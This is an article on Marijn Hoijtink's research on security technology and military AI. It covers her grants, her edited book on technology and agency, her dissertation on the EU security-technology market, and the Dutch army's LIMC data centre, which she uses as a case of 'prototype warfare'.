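# Marijn Hoijtink: career and research on security technology and military AI

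## Career, funded projects and the book with Matthias Leese

Marijn Hoijtink is a scholar of international relations at the University of Antwerp in Belgium. She studies how companies, officials and soldiers together make security and military technology, from airport security to the software armed forces use to pick targets. She is a research professor with the rank of associate professor and leads Platform Wars, a project on the role of technology companies in warfare.

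On her University of Antwerp profile, Hoijtink describes her approach as combining IR with critical security studies and science and technology studies (STS). Critical security scholars ask how people come to treat something as a threat, who does so and with what effects, whereas much other security research takes threats as given. STS scholars study how social choices shape science and technology, and how these in turn shape society. In studying a border database, for example, a critical security scholar would ask how travellers came to be seen as a security matter, while an STS scholar would look at how engineers and officials decided what the database records about them. Hoijtink asks both kinds of question and uses qualitative fieldwork to answer them.

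### Career

Hoijtink received her doctorate from the University of Amsterdam on 27 January 2016 with a dissertation on the European market for security technology, *Securing the European Homeland: Profit, Risk, Authority*. She then became an assistant professor at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, where she turned her attention to war. Her openDemocracy author profile from that period lists militarism and weapons research among her interests, and describes her main project as a study of artificial intelligence (AI) in military decision-making.

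She moved to Antwerp between May 2022 and February 2023. In February 2023 the Dutch government hosted the first global summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, and the think tank HCSS (2023) listed her among the panellists as an associate professor at Antwerp. Since 2023 she has been a member of the Young Academy of Flanders, a society of younger researchers and artists. She writes for general readers as well as for academic journals. In 2024 she published pieces on algorithmic targeting in the Dutch weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and on the war in Gaza in *The Conversation*.

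### Grants and collaborators

Over successive grants, Hoijtink has broadened her research from the engineers who design weapons to include the companies that supply military software and, most recently, the civilians affected by these technologies.

Hoijtink first studied engineers in Deadly Design, a project for which she won a Veni grant, the Dutch Research Council's award for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. The project examines the design of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Proponents expect these weapons to make war more precise and reduce casualties, while opponents consider them immoral and incompatible with the laws of war. Hoijtink argues that both sides overlook the design process, and that as long as no international restrictions exist, engineers largely determine how the weapons operate. According to VU Amsterdam's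 *NWO VENI-grant for the project 'Deadly Design'*, she asks how weapon engineers decide "who can be killed, when, and with what effects". Because much of their work happens out of public view, she planned to combine archival research with interviews of engineers and observation at military trade fairs. She took the project with her to Antwerp, and her author profile at The Conversation still lists the Dutch grant as the source of funding for her current research.

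Through Deadly Design, Hoijtink also came to work with Lauren Gould, a conflict scholar at Utrecht University who has become her most frequent collaborator. While Hoijtink was still in Amsterdam, the two set up a study with Gould's Utrecht programme, Intimacies of Remote Warfare, on what they call prototype warfare, an approach in which armed forces learn from Silicon Valley. Units following this approach work through informal contacts, often start projects without formal approval, and constantly experiment with prototypes, accepting that some will fail. The other two team members were Jack Davies and Dennis Jansen.

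The Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO) granted Hoijtink €812,370 for Platform Wars, according to its *Results Odysseus programme 2022* (2023). The Odysseus programme pays for researchers with careers abroad to build a group at a Flemish university. In 2022 FWO made eleven awards in Type II, the strand for researchers who are not yet as established as those in Type I, and Hoijtink's was the only one on a political subject. Her premise is that companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have changed how wars are fought much as they have changed shopping and social life, and that their exact role remains poorly understood. She proposes to study how networks of companies and armed forces produce shared ways of thinking about, practising and regulating political violence.

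Hoijtink has written with three collaborators in this area. Anneroos Planqué-van Hardeveld wrote with Hoijtink about TensorFlow, Google's set of tools for building machine learning models, and its military uses. *Platforms on the Frontline* (2025), written with Jasper van der Kist, a researcher on Platform Wars, examines the spread of the platform model among defence technology firms. *Technologies That Kill and the Companies That Design Them* (2025), written with Martine Jaarsma, who is also at Antwerp, considers how the design and development of military AI affect its compliance with international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in armed conflict.

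A second FWO grant, from 2025 to 2029, supports Hoijtink and Gould in a study of algorithmic warfare. The term covers the use of algorithms to interpret data and to advise on or make military decisions, including whom to target, so it applies even to software that only suggests targets and leaves an officer to approve every strike. Gould gave an example from Gaza in *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*, Utrecht University's announcement of the grant. Before the war, she said, the Israeli military might identify around 50 targets a year; during the war, with AI systems, the number rose to as many as 100 a day, and officers had 20 seconds to verify each one. Gould concludes that AI speeds up the "kill chain", the steps from identifying a target to launching an attack, and so probably increases civilian harm, whereas developers and military experts often claim that AI reduces it. Her figures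 on speed and volume don't show how much of the harm came from the software and how much from the orders and rules under which officers used it. The two researchers hope to address this kind of question.

They plan to follow algorithms along the whole kill chain in two cases, Ukraine and Gaza, from the programmers, start-ups and technology firms that make the software to its use in targeting and what civilians experience. According to the abstract in the University of Antwerp's *Ongoing projects*, they will look for "direct, reverberating, and compounding" harm, meaning the immediate damage of a strike and the effects that spread and accumulate afterwards. They also intend to do fieldwork in both places and build a virtual reality experience that shows the public the lines of responsibility. The funding pays for a doctoral researcher.

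Hoijtink and Gould lead the FWO study *Tracing the Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, which is part of both Platform Wars and a broader Utrecht University programme with a similar name, *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*. Gould leads the Utrecht programme with Jessica Dorsey, an assistant professor of international law, and it lists Hoijtink as a member. Dorsey works on the legal side, examining why and how states should regulate algorithmic warfare systems.

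The University of Antwerp's research fund finances Start-Up Warfare, which the university lists as running from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2028. Hoijtink and her colleagues are studying how dealings between armed forces and technology companies across NATO affect civilian harm, public accountability and democratic control. They have promised recommendations to NATO, industry, parliamentarians and others. A related project, co-supervised by the Antwerp political scientist Tom Sauer, is about European software start-ups and the norms of war they help to establish.

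The Global Arms Lab, another Antwerp project, corrects for a bias in most of the other projects. Hoijtink argues that research on arms production has concentrated on Western states and on the large contractors that build expensive weapons, although cheap systems in large numbers will probably matter more in future wars. Using Turkey as her case, she proposes to trace how technology, people and ideas circulate between countries and between corporate and military life. Her sources are military blogs, open-source images and observation at arms fairs.

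Hoijtink is also one of the lead coordinators of an FWO research network on technology, security and conflict, which runs from 2024 to 2029. It links scholars in Belgium whom institutional and disciplinary boundaries had kept apart. Its members study AI and drones, as well as technical standards and the exchange of data between databases. One of their stated aims is to train researchers in methods for studying secret or partly closed settings, since working in such settings is a practical difficulty in nearly every project described here.

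### The book on technology and agency

The theory behind these projects appears most fully in *Technology and Agency in International Relations* (2019), which Hoijtink edited during the Amsterdam years with Matthias Leese, another scholar of security technology. The book collects studies on subjects from drones to blockchains. In the opening chapter, *How (not) to talk about technology*, Leese and Hoijtink (2019) ask who or what has agency, the capacity to act or make a difference, when people and machines work together. They begin with the answers their own discipline has given.

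Realists, who see world politics as a contest between states with no authority above them, have treated technology mainly as a source of state power. William Ogburn wrote in 1949 that having steam power early helped Britain become the leading power of the nineteenth century. Liberal scholars put more weight on trade and exchange, and they see transport and communications technology as tying societies together. James Rosenau thought that microelectronics had helped set world politics on a new course, but only because ordinary people had also become more skilled and more engaged. Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas and norms give the material world its political meaning, agree that weapons and machines matter but explain change through shifts in norms. According to Leese and Hoijtink, scholars in all three schools treat technology as a finished thing that influences politics from outside,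 and rarely ask how people came to build it one way and not another.

They trace the omission to two views of technology, which they take from the IR scholar Daniel McCarthy. Instrumentalists regard technology as a neutral tool that people fully control and that acquires meaning only through use. But developers' preferences, institutions' budgets and rules, and the limits of materials shape a system before anyone uses it, so it reaches its users with political choices already in it. Essentialists regard technology as a driving force with its own direction. Some welcome this as progress and others, such as Lewis Mumford, fear it, but both see the outcome as settled in advance. Studies of how technologies develop provide evidence against this view by documenting controversies and alternatives that could have led to different outcomes.

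Leese and Hoijtink call both habits "determinist". The word suits the second better than the first, because someone who believes that people fully control their tools is hardly a determinist in the usual sense. Their stronger criticism is that both habits place technology outside politics. This is still a broad judgement of a large literature, and they concede that their summary does not do justice to decades of debate. They acknowledge, for example, that scholars in strategic studies have long researched military innovation, but argue that these scholars seldom get beyond viewing technology as an instrument for producing power.

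Leese and Hoijtink propose that researchers should follow how technologies are constructed, introduced and used, and stop treating agency as a property that a person or a machine either has or lacks. IR scholars had long debated whether human action or social structure explains events. In 1999 Patrick Jackson and Daniel Nexon suggested starting from relations instead, and asking how actors acquire the capacity to act. Leese and Hoijtink extend this idea to machines, arguing that "agency does not precede action, but action constitutes agency".

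In Leese and Hoijtink's examples, machines are less autonomous than public debate suggests. A military drone flies with a whole team of people on the ground. Counterterrorism software depends on analysts who feed it data and maintain it every day, and a security officer still has to check an alert from a surveillance camera and decide what to do about it. But the machines are also more than passive tools. The software selects the few records out of millions that an analyst will ever see, which shapes what the analyst can do next. Leese and Hoijtink call such combinations of people and equipment "socio-technical systems", a term from the sociologist John Law. They do not credit machines with consciousness or free will. They argue that machines affect political action, and that one can find out how only by studying particular systems at work, so they reject the idea of a general theory of technology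 and agency.

Leese's own chapter in the book, for example, examines what "meaningful human control" means for military weapons systems. Diplomats and campaigners widely agree that people should keep such control over autonomous weapons. Leese distinguishes several levels of automation. A system may recognise an object as a hostile tank and suggest a response to its operator, request consent before it fires, or fire on its own, with or without giving a person a chance to veto the shot. The E-International Relations reviewer notes that these arrangements make a weapon more or less likely to shoot, yet several of them could count as human control. On Leese's account, the decision to use force therefore results from how designers have divided the work between operator and machine, and a rule that only requires a human somewhere in the system leaves most of the question of control open.

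The same reviewer admires the book on the whole but has two reservations, one of them philosophical. Machines plainly perform tasks with social effects, but it is a further question whether they are "acting" or merely "functioning", and the reviewer thinks the editors acknowledge this question without engaging with it deeply. The editors do give a partial answer by defining agency by its effects and leaving out intention. That definition is enough to describe how a targeting system works, but it helps less when the system kills the wrong person, because courts and ordinary morality assign responsibility to someone who chose to act. Leese and Hoijtink acknowledge that their view of agency complicates the usual chain from decision to blame, but they offer no replacement for it.

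The other reservation is about evidence. The reviewer finds that most of the contributors treat the decisions behind a technology superficially and neglect office procedures, influential individuals and quarrels between interest groups. This would be a serious failing, because the book's editors ask for such detail. At least two chapters seem to avoid it. Mareile Kaufmann interviewed police staff, software developers and programmers to follow crime-prediction algorithms from first conception to retirement. Georgios Glouftsios similarly followed the European Union's visa database through years of feasibility studies, negotiation and redrafting. A second review, from Intimacies of Remote Warfare, is more favourable and raises neither objection, but its praise counts for less because Hoijtink ran the prototype warfare study with that Utrecht programme. Of her own research, Deadly Design comes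 closest to meeting the criticism about evidence, since its subject is the engineers' judgement.

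## Doctoral research on the European market for security technology

In her dissertation, *Securing the European ‘Homeland’* (2016), Hoijtink asks how the European Commission came to build a market for security technology when it had little authority over security. The Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes laws and runs programmes, but the member states control their own police forces and armies. From the early 2000s, the Commission paid for research into explosives detectors, border surveillance and disaster sensors, and tried to create a single market in which firms could sell them. Hoijtink argues that it did this by treating security as a matter of industry and trade, where it did have powers. She uses "homeland security", an American term that Europeans hardly used, because she wants readers to see the market as a political project. She had already covered part of this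 history in *Capitalizing on emergence* (2014), an article in *Security Dialogue*.

### From defence to "civil" security

The European Commission first tried to create a market for arms. In January 1996 it proposed to give European defence firms a home market like the one their American rivals had. European Voice (1996) reported that the plan was stuck by October because industry ministers would not decide without their colleagues in defence and foreign affairs. The Commission tried again in November 1997, when Julian Moxon reported for Flightglobal that the industry commissioner, Martin Bangemann, had warned that the industry was "too fragmented to be sustainable". The Commission conceded in a later policy paper, *European Defence* (2003), that member states had considered the most essential reforms premature.

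Article 296 of the EC Treaty also let each member state take whatever measures it thought necessary to protect its essential security interests in the arms trade, as long as they did not distort competition in products "not intended for specifically military purposes". The Commission therefore had much more freedom to act on civil products than on weapons.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the proposal returned in a new form. Hoijtink dates the term "civilian security" to around 2003 and says it was meant to convince member states that the EU had a role to play. In her article she treats the 2003 policy paper as the first to connect new threats, security technology and the single market. The paper supports this less well than she suggests. She quotes a phrase about the economic interests of "civil industrial sectors", but it comes from a passage on export controls and refers to industries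 such as nuclear power, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. Hoijtink inserts "security" in brackets, which changes the meaning. The paper did propose a pilot project for security research, but mainly to help with the EU's peacekeeping and crisis missions.

The turn to civil security is much clearer a year later. To plan the research, the Commission had convened a Group of Personalities with eight company chairmen and executives from firms such as Thales, BAE Systems, Finmeccanica and EADS. It also included members of the European Parliament, heads of research institutes, defence officials, a former president and a former prime minister. The membership list includes no police force, fire service or civil liberties organisation, although police forces and fire services were among the intended customers.

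The Group of Personalities' *Research for a Secure Europe* (2004) described threats as more diverse, less visible and less predictable than those of the Cold War, and said that "security without the support of technology is impossible". It proposed identifying threats first, then the missions needed to counter them, the capabilities those missions require, and finally the technologies. Countering terrorism, for example, requires border control, which requires surveillance, which requires sensors and satellites. The group admitted that unstable threats made future technological needs hard to foresee, but still asked for at least €1 billion a year. Romano Prodi, the European Commission's president, received the report four days after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Times Higher Education's *Prodi highlights need for urgency* (2004) reported that he called the bombs a reminder of the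 urgency.

The Commission first funded 39 pilot projects, costing €44.5 million, between 2004 and 2006. It then spent €1.4 billion on security research from 2007 to 2013 under its Seventh Framework Programme (FP7), the EU's general research fund. That was €200 million a year, a fifth of what the group had wanted. The Commission gave the programme to its department for enterprise and industry, although many had expected the research department to run it. One official complained to Hoijtink that the enterprise department was "not interested in policymaking".

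A European Parliament study of 91 of the programme's early projects, as summarised by the civil liberties group Statewatch, found that the main beneficiaries were the companies that had helped to define the research. Large defence firms such as Thales took part in 27 projects, which accounted for 57 per cent of the total value. The firms' own share of the money was smaller, because many partners split each project's budget.

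In July 2012 the European Commission published its *Security Industrial Policy*, which contained eight actions, including common certification for airport scanners and alarm systems, standards covering both civil and military products, and contracts under which public authorities would pay for development before a product existed. Its "overarching aim" was growth and employment in the security industry. In *The visible hand*, a critical history of the policy for Statewatch, Chris Jones (2016) quotes a Commission official who said in 2011 that whatever the Commission proposed "corresponds to the exact requirements of the sector". Industry groups welcomed the policy at first, but later complained that it was too modest and left out some of their demands.

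### A market that speculates twice

Hoijtink did her fieldwork while officials were putting this policy into practice. For the 2014 article, she conducted 24 interviews with Commission officials, industry representatives and journalists between June 2012 and November 2013. She also observed trade shows and workshops and closely read policy papers, especially the Group of Personalities report and an industry study by the consultancy Ecorys for the Commission. In one diagram, Ecorys drew the new civil market as a blank oval between the defence market and the private security market. Hoijtink uses such details to argue that diagrams, forecasts and trade fairs help create the market they are supposed to describe.

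Her main theoretical source is Melinda Cooper, who studied how American governments encouraged investment in biotechnology in the 1990s and 2000s. Cooper calls a threat "emergent" when nobody can say whether, where or when it will occur. Hoijtink finds the same idea behind the European market, which in her account is based on speculation about future threats and future profits. Investment doesn't depend on either materializing. An attack that experts predicted confirms their foresight, one they missed shows the need to prepare better, and a quiet year may mean the next crisis is close. Officials reasoned similarly about sales, describing the market as fragmented and immature and taking this as a reason to spend more on it.

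Hoijtink also traces the "civil" ideas to American military strategy. In the late 1990s American strategists promoted a "Revolution in Military Affairs", in which armed forces would win by sharing information faster than their enemies. Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka gave the best-known version in 1998. They wanted units to work as a network with a common picture of the battlefield, which required interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange data. Hoijtink found the same vocabulary at civil trade shows. At a Paris fair in 2013 Thales exhibited the Hypervisor, which the company promised would give operators of airports, power plants and transport systems a single live picture of events and advice on how to respond. EUROSUR, the EU's border surveillance system, likewise offered member states shared "situational pictures".

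Similar vocabulary is fairly weak evidence of military origins. Cebrowski and Garstka took their model from networked businesses, and the Group of Personalities noted that civilian firms had developed much of the technology behind the military revolution. Hoijtink acknowledges that ideas and technology moved in both directions between the civilian and military sectors. Police and ambulance crews also need radios that work together, regardless of military theory. Her evidence about companies is stronger. Firms that had integrated large military systems promoted integration as the future of civil security and claimed that only they were big enough to do the work.

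She describes these firms as only partly successful. Many intended customers, such as airports and urban transport operators, resisted taking responsibility for security and often refused to buy. The Commission's own transport department objected that market development alone could not solve such varied problems.

### Marketisation and privatisation

Hoijtink calls the overall process the marketisation of security, meaning that security policy comes to follow the aims of trade and market growth. This can happen without privatisation, the transfer of public tasks to private firms. For example, trade would shape airport security even if public employees screened every passenger, if officials chose the standard for their scanners partly to help European manufacturers export. According to the dissertation, marketisation shifts power towards institutions tied to the world economy, such as trade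 and finance ministries.

The Commission's 2012 policy left out guards and most other security services because the industry's export potential lay mainly in products. The Commission expected the most important future markets to be in Asia, South America and the Middle East. Export potential would have been little reason to leave out guards if the policy had been meant mainly to make Europeans safer.

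### Objections to buying ever more technology

Hoijtink discussed the conclusions of her dissertation in an interview with The Correspondent, the English-language site of the Dutch outlet De Correspondent. She argued that European authorities have let speculation about what might happen guide their security policy, and that companies reinforce the picture of a dangerous, fast-changing world through their reports, advertising and lobbying. She also concluded that the EU pursues industrial policy under the heading of security.

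Her example of the first was a panel at a security fair in Essen, Germany, in 2012. The moderator asked senior officials how they were preparing for an attack from outer space, and they discussed it seriously for twenty to thirty minutes. When the interviewer suggested that they must have meant satellites, Hoijtink replied, "No, an attack by actual aliens," and added that the panel had a product for that too. The anecdote shows how easily such a discussion could start, but one panel at a trade fair is not evidence of how the EU chose its projects.

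On practical grounds, Hoijtink objects to the belief that technology can solve everything. She uses "lock-in" to describe authorities that start buying technology and then can't stop, which is broader than the usual meaning of dependence on a supplier that has become too costly to leave. These authorities keep paying for the latest system without knowing whether it works or whether something else would work better. She points out that Europe already had several databases on travellers when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015 led to calls for more data. The attackers were already in France, and the authorities had failed to share the information they had on them. She also wonders whether the money for SNIFFLES, an EU project to build a device that detects explosives and drugs, would have been better spent elsewhere, since dogs can already do this.

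Hoijtink adds that spending on security is a political choice, because terrorism kills far fewer people than traffic. But deaths from terrorism might be low partly because of existing security measures. It would be more useful to compare how many lives another million euros would save in counterterrorism and in road safety. Hoijtink doesn't estimate this, but she complains that the promoters of new technology don't either.

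### The Commission's case and the evidence on results

The Commission had reasonable grounds to intervene. In 2012 it counted at least 27 separate national security markets, each with its own standards and tests. A manufacturer might have to certify the same scanner in every country, which raised costs, discouraged competition and wasted public money. Firms also hesitated to develop products when public authorities were almost the only buyers and might never place an order. The Commission promised to check research projects for their effects on society and fundamental rights, and to have a voluntary standard drawn up for building privacy into products. The European Commission (2021) later added that EU research strengthened Europe's autonomy in sensitive areas such as biometrics and AI.

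None of this conflicts with wanting Europeans to be safer, and an industrial policy is naturally about industry. Hoijtink's criticism applies more strongly to the research programme, whose stated purpose was security. The *Review of Security Measures in the 7th Research Framework Programme FP7 2007-2013*, written for the European Parliament, supports her criticism, finding that the research had mainly served industry and only partly addressed citizens' concerns.

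In an earlier conference abstract, *Security Market Integration in Europe* (2013), Hoijtink reported that "a vast majority" of FP7 security projects had produced neither clear policy initiatives nor working technology. She concluded that scholars had overstated how far such research changed the way the EU governs security. The abstract does not give the number of projects, and many were still running in June 2013.

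SECUR-ED was a €40 million security project on public transport. Its aims included enlarging the market for the industry, according to Intelligent Transport's *Learning from SECUR-ED, the largest security demonstration projects*. In *Performativity and the project* (2015), Hoijtink argued that its main function was to create a common security culture, or network, among operators, suppliers and researchers. Her argument explains how a programme could matter politically even if its devices failed. It is also harder to test as a result, because a project can count as influential whether or not anyone uses its results.

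Her methods can't show whether the technology works. Interviews with officials and executives are good evidence of how they justified the market, and trade shows are good evidence of how companies sell. Judging a detector would require its detection and false alarm rates, and records of how police or airport staff used it. Her list of interviewees for the 2014 article includes no such users. Simmonds, Teichler and colleagues did survey users for the official *Final Evaluation of Security Research under the Seventh Framework Programme* (2015), but users' opinions can't replace performance tests.

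Later evidence is mixed. Deloitte reviewed two decades of projects for the European Commission's *Study on strengthening EU-funded security research and innovation* (2025). According to SwissCore's *Fostering an EU security research ecosystem*, the study found that products still struggled to reach the market and that multinationals and repeat participants were overrepresented. The study also credited the research with €33.3 billion in output and around 200,000 jobs between 2015 and 2020. That is more than the 180,000 jobs the Commission had counted in the entire European security industry in 2011, so the figures depend heavily on what one counts. BayFOR's *20 years of EU security research* (2025), which also summarises the study, reports that the research improved the performance of security agencies, which is closer to the evidence Hoijtink's critics would need.

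SwissCore also reports that funding for security research decreased across successive EU programmes, even as international tensions rose. Jones puts the budget at €1.4 billion under FP7 and €1.7 billion for 2014 to 2020, so any decline must have come after 2020 or been in security's share of all research spending. A fall in the budget after 2020 would count against a simple reading of Hoijtink's argument, in which fear of future threats keeps budgets growing.

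### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The EU no longer has to label defence research as civil to support it. In February 2016 a second Group of Personalities, which, like the first, included defence executives, asked for at least €3.5 billion for defence research, according to Agence Europe's *Group of personalities recommends substantial defence research budget* (2016). The European Commission set up a dedicated fund the following year with its *Launching the European Defence Fund* (2017).

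Civil security research continues alongside it under Horizon Europe, the current research programme. The European Commission's home affairs department, which is responsible for security, now helps to run this research, but the department's web page *Innovation and security research* still lists the security industry's competitiveness as an aim. The draft 2025 work programme, part of the European Commission's *Horizon Europe* (2025), opens with "rapidly changing threats", much as the Group of Personalities did in 2004. Almost 40 new projects were represented at a Brussels seminar in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Projects to Policy Seminar* (2026). The European Research Executive Agency's *Strengthened security research and innovation* gives an indicative budget of €41 million for the strand of the 2025 call that covers innovation by small firms and public purchasing of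 research. Applications for that strand's next round closed on 5 November 2026, and the agency expects to announce the results in April 2027.

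## A Dutch army data centre and the idea of prototype warfare

Hoijtink argued that any outcome in the European security market could justify more spending. She makes a similar argument about armed forces that experiment with new technology, which have no reason to stop after a failure if they count every failure as a lesson. Her main case is the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), a data centre that the Dutch army set up in March 2020 and that collected data on Dutch citizens without a legal basis. She wrote about it alone in 2022 and with Lauren Gould, Martine Jaarsma and Jack Davies in 2023.

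### The centre and its reports

The army wanted its own analysts well before the pandemic. Its commanders thought the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, focused too much on strategic questions to help them with operations. They also wanted to practise "information manoeuvre", the defence ministry's term for gathering and analysing information and using it quickly to act and fight. In December 2019 the army's intelligence command, JISTARC, formed unit 109 to train soldiers to collect and analyse public data from the live internet, including social media.

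Dutch law did not allow this. The army may collect such data widely on operations abroad, but at home in peacetime it must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. To help civilian authorities, it needs a formal request and the government's approval. Unit 109 had no such request and no exemption from the privacy rules.

The pandemic gave the army a way to proceed. On 19 March 2020, a week after the first lockdown measures, it ordered the creation of LIMC. *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues, 2023) shows that the new centre took over unit 109's staff, barracks and aims. The army assigned it to inform military and civilian decisions about the pandemic and to gain experience with information manoeuvre.

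LIMC first forecast which hospitals would run short of respirators and masks. From April it also reported on arson attacks on 5G masts, demand at food banks and whether young people were following the rules. In June it added weekly reports on disinformation, such as stories about 5G and Bill Gates. It sent alerts, called SpotReps, on urgent matters such as a protest in The Hague or a likely second wave of infections. To study public opinion, an analyst typed search terms into a commercial media monitoring tool, which returned word clouds and scored reactions to the news as positive, negative or neutral.

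LIMC produced 87 reports in eight months, according to *Grondslag gezocht* ("Basis Sought"), the report of an independent commission of inquiry, the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC. Its mailing list peaked in August 2020 at 94 addressees, including people at the police, the office of the national counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV), several ministries and the fire service.

### Exposure and inquiries

In late August 2020 defence ministry officials told LIMC to stop sending its reports to outsiders, but the army kept planning a permanent centre. On 16 November the newspaper NRC Handelsblad revealed that LIMC was collecting data on Dutch citizens. The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, halted its data collection and analysis on 27 November. The ministry's data protection officer then found that LIMC had processed personal data as "bycatch", without a legal basis. In May 2021 the Tweede Kamer, the lower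 house of parliament, debated the affair, and one member accused the ministry of running a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment. Bijleveld apologised, and the house called for an independent inquiry.

The commission finished its report in December 2022. It concluded that the armed forces had deployed themselves inside the Netherlands for eight months, which would have been unlawful even if LIMC had handled no personal data. It found no sign that LIMC had searched for individuals or kept profiles of them. LIMC's reports named fifty people, all of them members of the government, politicians, administrators, researchers or participants in public debate. The commission estimated that LIMC had processed personal data on a limited scale, though nobody had preserved the records needed to measure this.

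Gould and colleagues write in their abstract that LIMC "unlawfully tracked and algorithmically predicted" citizens' sentiment and behaviour. This fairly describes LIMC's work on overall public opinion, but it suggests closer surveillance of individuals than the commission found. The case is stronger evidence that the army exceeded its authority than that it carried out mass surveillance.

### An experimental way of warfare

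In *‘Prototype warfare’* (2022), Hoijtink treats LIMC as an example of a wider turn to prototype warfare in Western armed forces, which field unfinished systems early and improve them through use. Robert Leonhard, a US lieutenant colonel, coined the term in 1998. He argued that industrial-age armies could rely on mass production because technology changed at a moderate pace. He expected technology to advance too fast for that in the information age, so he argued that armies should build limited numbers of prototypes for particular missions.

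Hoijtink describes how armed forces are putting prototype warfare into practice. In the United States, the Defense Innovation Unit uses a special type of contract to buy prototypes without the usual procurement rules, and the army has held experiments every two weeks under its Project Convergence. The general in charge of Project Maven, the Pentagon's machine learning project, described it as the beginning of prototype warfare. The British Army assigned a unit in Cyprus to try out new technology on exercises and operations. The Dutch defence ministry set up "field labs" with start-ups and universities, and Hoijtink counts LIMC among them. The budget of the Dutch army's unit for such experiments grew from €250,000 in 2017 to €20 million in 2019.

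She calls the result the "experimental way of warfare", adapting a phrase from Antoine Bousquet. In *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, Bousquet argued that since the eighteenth century armed forces have organised themselves around the leading scientific ideas of their time. He distinguished four regimes of warfare, whose characteristic technologies were the clock, the engine, the computer and the network. Hoijtink proposes a further regime, in which armed forces organise themselves around experiment.

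Her understanding of experiment comes largely from Michelle Murphy, who studied development programmes in Bangladesh in the 1970s. Murphy found that trials and pilot projects spread beyond laboratories and clinics until experimenting had become an ordinary way of governing people. If a trial did not work, its organisers concluded that they needed a better one. Whatever the result, the infrastructure for further trials remained. Hoijtink argues that armed forces now work in the same way. Any result yields data, so they treat a failed prototype as a reason to build the next one, and critics who point out that the technology doesn't work have little effect. Officials can also deflect legal and ethical objections by saying that a project was only an experiment. She fears that military intervention will come to look like an opportunity to learn, while the failures harm people in the countries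 concerned.

Bijleveld's defence of LIMC fits this argument. She told parliament that the centre was "experimental in character". In a later letter she explained that the army had used the crisis to set up an experimental environment because civilian authorities urgently needed help and because it was important to experiment. This failed as a legal defence. The army may experiment to prepare its troops, but it must obey ordinary peacetime law while doing so, and LIMC's analyses of events around COVID-19 counted as deployment. The commission criticised the army for applying the label "experiment" without assessing the legal risks.

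LIMC therefore only partly supports the claim that experimental warfare resists criticism. Journalists, lawyers and members of parliament stopped LIMC, but they objected to its lack of a legal basis. Gould and colleagues point out that nobody challenged the underlying idea that the army should experiment with information manoeuvre. Hoijtink does not count how many prototypes armed forces have dropped after poor results, which would test her argument directly.

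Hoijtink concedes that prototype warfare is not a clear break with network-centric warfare, a doctrine from the late 1990s whose vocabulary she had already found at civil security fairs. She says the difference is that armed forces now experiment more widely and treat experimentation as an end in itself.

### What held the centre together

For the 2023 article, Gould and colleagues coded 1,600 pages of emails, minutes and orders that the ministry had released after a request from NRC Handelsblad. Following Tania Li, they treat LIMC as an "assemblage", a collection of people, technologies and rules that holds together only as long as someone keeps working at it. They found that LIMC survived months of objections from lawyers because of entrepreneurialism, informality and experimentation.

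They use "entrepreneurialism" to mean a preference for quick initiatives over established procedure. Before unit 109 officially started, its commander asked for a launch event to "seize the publicity opportunity" and show that the army was worth investing in. Ministry lawyers replied that soldiers could gather intelligence only where the law allowed it, whatever they were able or eager to do. The army showed the same drive after the ministry told LIMC to stop circulating its reports. In a memo of September 2020, which the army commander later approved, its planners wrote that LIMC was "here to stay". They discussed the logistics of a permanent unit at length but did not mention that LIMC lacked a legal basis.

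LIMC's dealings with the NCTV were informal. LIMC needed another agency to ask for its help, and some of its members knew people at the NCTV, which agreed to make the request. LIMC started work before the ministry had approved it, and military lawyers told it to avoid personal data in the meantime. The ministry's policy department eventually refused to sign. Its officials complained that the military regularly offered help to partners informally and started the legal process "only after the fact".

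In their discussion of experimentation, the researchers describe how LIMC tried out its products on real recipients. In June 2020 it sent the police a SpotRep about the planned protest in The Hague, although the police had not formally requested one. An officer replied that they were "very impressed" and asked LIMC to add a colleague to the mailing list. As demand for the reports grew, the army's senior command decided to make the centre permanent.

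The commission interviewed about forty people, saw an unredacted version of the ministry's timeline and gave a less theoretical explanation. It blamed rivalry between the army and the ministry, poor professional judgement, the pressure of the pandemic and a legal system that no longer fitted modern conflict. The two accounts differ most over the media monitoring tool. Gould and colleagues identify it as Meltwater, a marketing product, and say staff used it as a workaround because lawyers had repeatedly forbidden them to use tweets and Facebook groups. The commission found that a conversation with the ministry's privacy staff had led LIMC to believe, wrongly, that the tool processed no personal data. Both may be right, since staff could have looked for a way around the rules and sincerely believed that the one they found was legal.

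The evidence supports the researchers' main point. The army had tried to do the same work with unit 109 before the pandemic, so the crisis explains the timing of LIMC better than its purpose. The commission agreed that COVID-19 had given the army an opportunity to set up LIMC as well as a reason.

### From a domestic centre to war

Although LIMC chose no targets and worked in a country at peace, Hoijtink uses it to ask whether the wish to experiment will drive military intervention. She has some evidence for a connection. The army founded LIMC partly to improve military operations, and has said openly that it wants to test technology in conflict areas such as the Sahel, not least because it faces fewer legal restrictions there.

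She also writes that Bijleveld admitted that the army had used the pandemic because it could not experiment in combat at the time, but her footnote cites no such statement by the minister. In the passage from her letter in the 2023 article, Bijleveld mentions only the urgency of the crisis and the importance of experimenting.

Even if the army would have preferred to experiment in combat, that does not mean governments send troops abroad to experiment. To show that they do, Hoijtink would need an example of a government that decided to intervene partly to test technology, and she gives none. Her evidence better supports the narrower claim that armed forces already on a mission will use it to experiment on people who have less legal protection than the Dutch.

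The difference in legal protection also limits what researchers can learn about war from LIMC. Because the army has broader powers to collect data abroad, much of what was unlawful in the Netherlands might be lawful on a mission. A newspaper would then have no breach to expose, and researchers would probably have no internal emails to read. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy has made detailed studies of comparable military projects rare. They also say that how the police and the NCTV used LIMC's predictions still needs to be studied.

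### The military case for prototypes

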